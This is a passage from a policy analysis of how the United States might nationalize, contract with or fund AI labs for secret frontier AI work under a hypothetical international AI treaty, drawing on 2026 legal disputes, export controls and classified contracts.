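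Even those 12 points might have another cause. According to MIRI, governments would agree to a halt only once they were badly frightened. The same fear could lead them to take control of their labs. A better test would compare work the treaty restricts with work it doesn't. Suppose a treaty caps new training but lets armies use existing models. If the cap drives work into secrecy, training should become secret faster than military use does. If competition is responsible, both should become more secret at about the same rate, and so should similar work in countries that never signed.

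| What observers see | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training teams move from companies to the defense ministry soon after a civilian-only agreement | The treaty |
| Chips disappear from sales records between the start of talks and the first official register | The treaty |
| Classified work keeps growing at its old rate | Competition |
| Countries outside the treaty classify their work as fast as members do | Competition |

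Most of these signs would reveal classified or exempt programs, which often have public budgets, contracts or job openings. A successful covert program would leave none of these, and its researchers might appear to have retired or changed fields. Missing chips would be the best evidence of a covert program, if someone had compared factory and sales records with the chips in known data centers before the talks began. The timing matters because a government that planned to cheat would have the most reason to hide chips before it signed.

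## Government takeover of AI companies

A government that wanted to continue frontier work in secret would need model weights, computers and skilled staff, most of which are now at private companies. If it nationalized a lab, it would get the weights, but it might not get the staff, who could resign, or the computers, which some labs rent. Anthropic, for example, gets computing power from Amazon, so a government that seized Anthropic would still need Amazon's cooperation.

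American officials can also direct a lab without owning it, and in 2026 they began to do so.

### Outright seizure

An American president has no general power to seize a company. In 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the leading case on such seizures. The Court held that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him this power, and Congress had rejected a similar power for labor disputes in 1947. In a concurring opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

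Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let presidents requisition property for defense, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Congress let the title lapse on 30 June 1953, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2025). A narrower power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote that law with factories and mines in mind, and nobody has tested it on an AI lab.

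A new law would therefore give a president a much stronger legal basis for a takeover. A draft AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization," but that mention would not authorize a president to nationalize a company.

A lawful seizure would also be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation," which courts usually set at market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026) and Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). At those prices, the two would cost about $1.8 trillion, more than the United States spends on defense in a year. Google's AI lab would be harder to take because officials would first have to separate it from the rest of Google.

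A treaty might lower the price a government would have to pay to take over AI companies. If the treaty stopped the companies from training better models, investors would expect smaller profits, and the companies' market value would fall before the takeover.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The remaining parts of the Defense Production Act let the government force a company to work for it without changing the company's ownership. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders, make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Agencies routinely use the power to prioritize orders. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

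On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the threat that month. In Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the answer depends on what officials demand:

| Demand | Legal footing |
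|---|---|
| The existing model, ahead of other customers | Well established |
| The existing model, without the company's limits on its use | Disputed, though the broad wording on allocation may favor the government |
| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Weaker, because this looks like a new product |

The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. An order to train a new frontier model for the government would raise the same problem as forced retraining, at least if the company had stopped such work because of a treaty. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Refusing would expose the company to criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order.

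Hegseth's threat never reached a court. By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped it, Lawfare reported, and declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain instead. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, because companies may give in rather than find out whether the threat would hold up in court. Hegseth's threat also met political opposition from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said Congress had not passed the act to help officials "extort American companies," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

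A president who planned to rely on the act for a long secret program would also need Congress to keep renewing it. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. That bill would extend them for five years and set conditions on the president's use of Title I. The powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority over other orders, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains.

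### Export controls

The government has gone furthest with export controls. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

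Officials said they feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order's legal basis was shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a rule about military intelligence and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the military intelligence rule covers only users tied to a few named countries, while the order covered all foreigners. The essay also argues that using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because users receive answers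 but not the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

The government lifted the controls a week later, 18 days after imposing them. By then it had decided which American companies could use Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had agreed to let it screen users of a new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give federal officials its future frontier models to test before release. The government gained this influence without buying shares or winning a court case.

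Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the June settlement covered only those two models, so any lab's next model could face a similar order. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that do not cooperate.

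Export controls can stop a company from sharing a model but can't make it build one, so they are more useful for restricting access to a lab's existing work than for starting a secret program.

### Government shares in AI companies

In early June 2026, President Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing government stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one plan, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, Techdirt quoted reports that OpenAI had offered a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion.

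The idea has recent precedents. By April the government had become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). Neither company became secret as a result, and Intel still publishes its accounts and sells chips to the public.

A 5 percent stake would not let officials run OpenAI, and a fund for households is unrelated to hiding research. Half the shares might give officials control, depending on the voting rights attached. But even a small stake could affect support for a treaty. If limits on training halved OpenAI's value, the fund would lose more than $21 billion, and households expecting dividends would have a reason to oppose the agreement.

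### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump calls it the "Super Intelligence Force," after his preferred name for AI.

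The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It ends on 12 February 2027, so the main decisions were still open in early December. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members at the first meeting asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which labs warn the government about security breaches and other problems. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate late warnings.

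This is still far from a takeover. A reporting system belongs to the first stage of the sequence The Cairo Review describes, in which officials learn more about what the labs are doing. The June export order went further, because officials briefly decided who could use a model. Having an intelligence chief as chairman might make secrecy more likely later, but Trump also asked the task force to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups.

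### From ownership to secrecy

Buying or seizing a company transfers property. To make the company's research secret, the new owners would have to change how it works:

1. **Restrict the staff.** Researchers would need security clearances, which foreign citizens generally cannot get. The June order showed how disruptive this could be, since it cut some of Anthropic's own researchers off from the models they worked on.
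2. **Stop publishing.** The lab would no longer release papers, test results or new models. It could keep selling its older models, and customers might not notice much change at first.
3. **Bring in state security.** Government guards and counterintelligence officers would protect the site, and the most sensitive work would move to computers with no internet connection. Staff who leaked classified information could go to prison, whereas a private employer can usually only fire or sue them.

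These measures would hide the lab's work, but they could not easily hide the takeover, so nationalization is a poor way to begin a covert program. Shareholders would want compensation, and some would probably sue, as the steel companies did. Foreign researchers would lose their jobs and could talk to reporters. A rival government would soon know that a classified program existed, even if it could not find out what the program had achieved.

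Public ownership could also make AI more open. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centers would operate like public utilities. Schneier and Sanders expect the most important models to become more transparent as a result. But the national laboratories at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons in secret, even though they also publish a great deal of science. A public AI lab could similarly add a classified division without another change of ownership.

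The journalist Spencer Ackerman also wants public ownership, and his reasons show how the two aims could conflict. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few "oligarchs" whose labs the public cannot see into. A government that accepted the comparison with weapons might take over the labs and then keep them secret, as governments do with nuclear weapons design.

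### Whether officials would need to own a lab

Many AI policy researchers expect soft nationalization, with government ownership only as a last resort. They argue that officials could approve large training runs, screen customers, place representatives inside labs and direct some of the research, all without buying the company. Full ownership would be costly and invite lawsuits. It could slow the work, because private competition has helped put American companies ahead.

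The events of 2026 support this view. Officials dropped the Defense Production Act threat within days and lifted the export controls within three weeks, after gaining promises from Anthropic. They never tried to take over the company. But this record is short and comes from a period with no treaty, when the companies were free to build frontier models and had strong commercial reasons to continue. If an agreement banned private frontier work, a government that wanted more of it would need to replace that incentive with its own money and orders.

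Adam Thierer, who also opposes AI treaties, rejects even partial government ownership of AI companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that if the government held shares, officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition does this better. He would deal with AI's problems through ordinary taxes and regulations. His argument gives a government that wants the best technology a good reason not to nationalize a lab, but it has less force for a government that mainly wants secrecy or wants the work to stop.

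### How likely a takeover is under each agreement

If an international agreement restricted only civilian AI, the United States would probably take much more control of its labs, because officials who wanted frontier work to continue would have to bring it under military authority. The companies would have reasons to cooperate, since their research teams would otherwise have little frontier work to do, so the government usually wouldn't need to seize them. A lab could instead work under contract or sell one division, and its researchers could move to a government employer.

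A full takeover would become more likely if a company refused to cooperate or neared bankruptcy. As a rough guess, there is a 15 percent chance that the United States would take majority ownership of a leading lab within five years of a civilian-only agreement. Soft nationalization in that period seems more likely than not.

A comprehensive agreement would remove the main legal advantage of a takeover. Nationalizing a famous company would also attract inspectors just when a cheating government needed to avoid them. Such a government would do better to leave the companies alone and quietly recruit some of their researchers.

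A government might still nationalize a lab to carry out a comprehensive agreement. Leaders frightened enough to halt frontier development might not trust private owners to guard the most powerful weights or keep large clusters idle. The MIRI draft would not require nationalization, since it would let companies keep their data centers under monitoring. A reasonable guess is that the chance of majority government ownership is about 5 to 10 percent over five years, with enforcement the most likely motive. The chance that the United States would take over a lab to break the agreement in secret is probably no more than 1 or 2 percent.

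## Classified contracts with private labs

A government can have a company work in secret without owning it. American firms have built spy satellites and warplanes under classified contracts for decades. Lockheed was publicly traded throughout its work on the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft that first flew in 1981 and that the Air Force did not acknowledge until 1988.

AI labs already have contracts for classified work, but the publicly known ones mostly concern using models the labs built for ordinary customers.

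### How a company does secret work

A company needs a **facility clearance** from the US government before it can handle classified information. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and security officials then examine its owners, managers and foreign investors. If foreigners have too much influence, the company may have to put the classified work in a separate subsidiary under American directors. This could affect AI labs, several of which have raised money from state funds in the Gulf.

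Each employee on the project also needs a **personnel clearance**. Investigators check the person's finances, foreign contacts and past, which can take months. Even cleared employees can see only the information their job requires, so most people at a lab might know nothing about a colleague's secret project.

Classified work takes place in approved buildings, on networks with no connection to the public internet. To run a model there, a lab has to bring in a copy of the weights, and only cleared staff can work on the model. The contract comes with instructions about what is secret. Often the public can learn that a contract exists and how much it could be worth, but not what the company will do. For the most sensitive programs, officials also hide the contract's existence.

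Even when officials release contract papers, outsiders can struggle to establish what a company agreed to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes files that The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon. One heavily redacted OpenAI contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

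The Pentagon assigns its cloud computing systems an Impact Level based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information and includes GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. Level 6 is for secret information. Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "Impact Level 7" a semi-official term.

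A lab could do three quite different things on these networks:

1. run a finished model on secret information
2. train an existing model further on secret data
3. train a new frontier model in secret

A treaty that limits training would not affect the first. It would allow or forbid the second depending on the size of the run, and its purpose would be to prevent the third.

### Running finished models

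In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was the first of their models on classified networks, through the defense software company Palantir. In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told technology executives that the military wanted frontier models on its classified systems as well as its unclassified ones, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*.

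On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use." The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Breaking Defense reported that a few were still settling their contracts, and officials did not disclose payments or starting dates.

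By September, soldiers were using some of these models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael comparing how users of Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, liked ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

Companies are also building more places to do classified computing. In June Amazon launched a cloud service for contractors' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). In July CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud inside secure data centers for American defense and intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

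None of this would breach a cap on training, but it would matter to inspectors because chips that run models can usually train them too. Each new classified data center also gives the government more of the cleared staff and secure computing that a secret training program would need.

### Training models on secret data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports, using copies of the models in secure, accredited data centers. Models already on secret networks could read classified documents to answer questions, but they did not learn from them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified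 data*. Officials meant to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that these sites have opened. The "military-tuned" models that Vincent describes are on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, so they are not evidence that the plan has gone ahead.

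A model can sometimes repeat what it learned in training, so if a lab trained a model on secret reports, the weights would probably have to stay secret too. The lab could not sell that version to the public or easily use it to improve its commercial products.

Whether a treaty would allow such training depends on its scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose the Pentagon trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or about 15 million documents of 500 words. That takes

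6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The MIRI draft would not require a report, because the run uses less than 10²² FLOP. With ten times as many documents, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. With twenty times as many, the run would be illegal. A run on a trillion-parameter model would need the inspectors' approval even with the original 15 million documents.

The Pentagon would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into a building that holds American intelligence. It could keep its training runs small, or ask for the lighter inspection that the MIRI draft offers military sites. But inspectors who could check the chips without seeing what they were computing would have trouble telling a small, permitted run from part of a large, forbidden one.

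### Training a new frontier model in secret

No known public evidence shows that any company is secretly training a new frontier model for the American government. That absence is weak evidence that no such program exists, since officials can classify a program's existence. But the May agreements concern the use of models, and the March plan would start from models that companies had already built.

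The most suggestive document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for providing security agencies with enough computing power. The roadmap "should include" high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale," if Congress provides the money. The memorandum does not itself order construction. A White House *Fact Sheet* describes the facilities as places to run future AI systems and does not mention training them.

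Trump also allowed agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products are unsuitable, and ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. Either could cover work unknown to the public. But he also told agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which suggests that most of those staff did not already have something better. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, though the official was comparing Claude with the unclassified platform and might not know about a secret program.

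The known contracts are also small relative to the cost of frontier training. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 13,000 H100s. Those chips would have cost roughly $400 million in 2025, twice the maximum value of each lab's contract that year. A lab could use chips it already owned, but it would then have to hide the use of a large commercial cluster from many of its own staff.

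The government now has little reason to pay private labs for secret frontier training, because companies train frontier models with investors' money and then offer them to the military. A treaty that stopped commercial training would end that supply, so the absence of secret frontier training today is weak evidence of what officials would do under a treaty.

### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best recent evidence on whether a lab can turn down military work. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

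Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in military systems a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

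Trump banned Anthropic from the whole government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The company sued, and the two main rulings went in different directions:

- In late August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of Hegseth's two designations and blocked both of the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.
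- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about buying secure technology. Two of the three judges accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three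 major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider bans are blocked. The Pentagon has found Claude hard to replace. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and a week later Michael said about 10 percent of the classified work had still not moved off Claude. Breaking Defense also mentioned May reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

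So a company can refuse, but at a financial cost. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, though that is a small fraction of the company's valuation. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in. Anthropic had been willing to do classified work in general, but refused to drop limits on how the military used a model. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a lab would respond if the government asked it to train a new model in secret, especially if a treaty had closed its commercial frontier business.

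### What refusal achieves

One lab's refusal also has little effect if another lab accepts. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work the day after Anthropic refused. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes," but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its cleared engineers would monitor how the military used it.

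The contract bars OpenAI's model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, which is weaker than a full ban. OpenAI says the contract holds the military to the rules in force at signing, even if officials later change them. That promise may matter soon, because Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in the June memorandum.

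Trump also told agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or weaken an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could conflict with OpenAI's claim to full control over its safety filters. If OpenAI updated a filter so that the model refused more military requests, officials might call the update a change that needed their approval. Whether and how the two sides have settled this is not public.

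Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects these policies to become contract terms.

Michael responded to the dispute by signing up more suppliers, because he thought the military had been wrong to depend on one model. Having more suppliers also reduces any single lab's leverage. Labs would have more leverage over secret frontier training, because only a few companies have the staff and experience for it. If they all refused, the government would have to hire their researchers one by one or force a company to cooperate.

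### Why this route needs little new law

A classified contract, unlike a takeover, requires only a willing company. The clearance system already exists, agencies can already sign such contracts, and Congress has let the Pentagon make prototype deals that are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. The government can also use the contract to set conditions on a company without passing a law for the whole industry.

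The main limit on classified contracts is money, because Congress would have to fund a large program. But Congress already approves parts of the defense and intelligence budgets in classified documents that few people outside the relevant committees read, so a lab could begin frontier work without a public vote on whether to create the program.

### How likely secret contracts are under a treaty

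These are rough guesses about what the United States would do with private labs within five years of joining each kind of agreement:

| Activity | Civilian-only agreement | Comprehensive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models on secret networks | Almost certain, and legal | Almost certain, and legal |
| Further training on secret data | About 90 percent, and legal | About 70 percent for runs within the limits |
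| Training a new frontier model in secret | About 65 percent, and legal | About 3 to 5 percent, in breach of the treaty |

A civilian-only agreement would give the government and the labs a reason to sign classified contracts, because the government would lose its supply of new commercial models and the labs would lose their frontier work. Governments also often leave the military out of AI rules. The European Union's AI Act excludes defense entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The estimate is no higher than 65 percent because the United States might instead put the work in a government laboratory, or might hold back if it thought China was doing the same.

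Under a comprehensive agreement, a lab would be a risky partner for a covert program. Inspectors would already be watching its data centers and interviewing its researchers. Its lawyers would have to approve a contract for work that the treaty, and probably American law, prohibited. If the lab refused, the government could not punish it as publicly as it punished Anthropic, because a lawsuit might expose the program.

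Companies sometimes help with secret programs of doubtful legality. After the attacks of September 2001, American phone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without the usual court orders. At least one company, Qwest, reportedly refused. The public learned of the program only in 2005, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies that had helped from lawsuits. But those companies mostly gave the agency access to networks they already ran. To train a frontier model, a lab would need many researchers and thousands of chips, and foreign inspectors would be looking for both.

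## National AI projects on the model of the Manhattan Project

A government could also develop frontier AI itself, much as the United States ran the project that built the first atomic bombs. It would put the country's best chips in a few guarded data centers, give those sites priority for electricity, move researchers from rival labs onto one team, and make everyone follow the same secrecy rules.

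Pooling companies' chips in a national project would allow larger training runs. If three companies had 100,000 chips each, a project with all 300,000 could finish a run three times as large as any one company could in the same time. The researchers would also stop repeating each other's experiments, although they would lose the pressure of competition. Advocates of a national project mostly want to beat China, protect model weights from theft and put the most powerful AI under government command.

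### Proposals for an American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that sometime between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location and the government would rush to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He thought officials would do this once they saw that AI secrets mattered as much as the blueprints of a bomber or a submarine. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and notes that he invests in AI. There is no public sign that such a project has begun, but the period he named has only just started.

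In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at all mental tasks. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI and data center companies through long contracts rather than replace them, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their orders the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategy.

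Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how to build a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Lab insiders told them that foreign governments regularly stole model weights, and one researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab."

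Most of this testimony is anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out parts of their report. They also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft security key. These cases show that China spies on American technology companies, but none shows that a frontier model's weights were stolen. The claim that spies are inside every lab is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish it.

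The Harrises also toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, who thought a sabotage attack costing less than $30,000 could close a $2 billion site for at least six months. Many data center parts come from China, and moving the supply chains would take years. The Harrises therefore want the United States to start building a secure data center early, with its most sensitive computers on an isolated network, and to run operations to disrupt rival projects alongside it.

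The plan calls for keeping the project's contents secret but does not require hiding its existence. One aim is to let the United States identify who attacked a site, so that it can credibly threaten to retaliate. In arms control terms, the project would be classified but not covert. It is also meant to win a race, which makes it an alternative to a treaty rather than a way to evade one.

### The Genesis Mission

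The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. In his order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Department of Energy leads the mission. The department's 17 national laboratories include the three that look after America's nuclear weapons.

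Trump told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and experimental equipment in one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2026).

A year later, Genesis is mostly a public research program. In July 2026 officials outlined a $5 billion effort across several agencies (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). By October it had 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) names the institution leading each of the latest large awards, which are worth $159 million and cover subjects such as fusion, enzymes and particle physics. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic,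 Google and other companies have promised AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The mission also has ordinary budget disputes, and its director, Darío Gil, has had to answer reports that his office was diverting money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

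No public evidence shows Genesis training frontier models. Companies have promised it access to theirs, and the first model in its own series, Genesis-Science-1, will have open weights that anyone can download. The department is building it with Arcee, a small American lab whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. That model uses only about 13 billion of them for each token, and Arcee trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took

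6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 75 times larger than Arcee's. But a new model the size of Arcee's would still exceed the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the department would need a license from the treaty's Technical Body. A strict agreement would therefore restrict open government science as well as secret frontier work.

Genesis also includes classified work. A week after Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, asked companies how they could help it develop AI on classified systems. The request, which NNSA (2025) announced publicly, mentioned "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering." In January 2026 the agency began a $10 million pilot with Amazon's cloud business in a classified computing environment, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps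 AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. The platform's first practical demonstration was also an NNSA project. In May, government scientists dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah, and NNSA (2026) said that AI and 3D printing had made it 15 times cheaper to develop than it would have been with traditional methods.

### The comparison in numbers

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $36 billion in today's money. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them construction workers and plant operators who did not know what they were making. At its height, the uranium site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used around 300 megawatts of electricity, about 1 percent of the national supply.

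The Harrises thought the United States might need a secure AI data center of about one gigawatt. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so a gigawatt would run roughly 700,000 of them. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $22 billion. The building and power equipment might cost another $12 billion.

| | Manhattan Project | AI project with a one-gigawatt data center |
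|---|---|---|
| Cost in today's money | About $36 billion | About $34 billion |
| Staff, apart from builders | Tens of thousands | Perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Electricity | About 300 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Share of national electricity | About 1 percent | About 0.2 percent |

The staff figure for the AI project is a guess, based on Scher and colleagues' count of about 5,000 technical staff at all the top AI companies. Together, those companies spend far more than $34 billion. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers over four years, about 14 times what the Manhattan Project cost. But much of that computing power will serve customers, and a secret project would have few customers. The roughly 13,000 H100s needed for a single three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only about 18 megawatts.

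A government could probably hide the cost of such a project. During the Second World War, congressional leaders helped hide the bomb's costs in the War Department's budget, according to CAFE, a legal commentary site. CAFE argues that this was easier to justify in a declared war, and that large peacetime science programs, such as Apollo, went through Congress openly. Still, $34 billion spread over three years would be about 1 percent of American defense spending, part of which is already secret.

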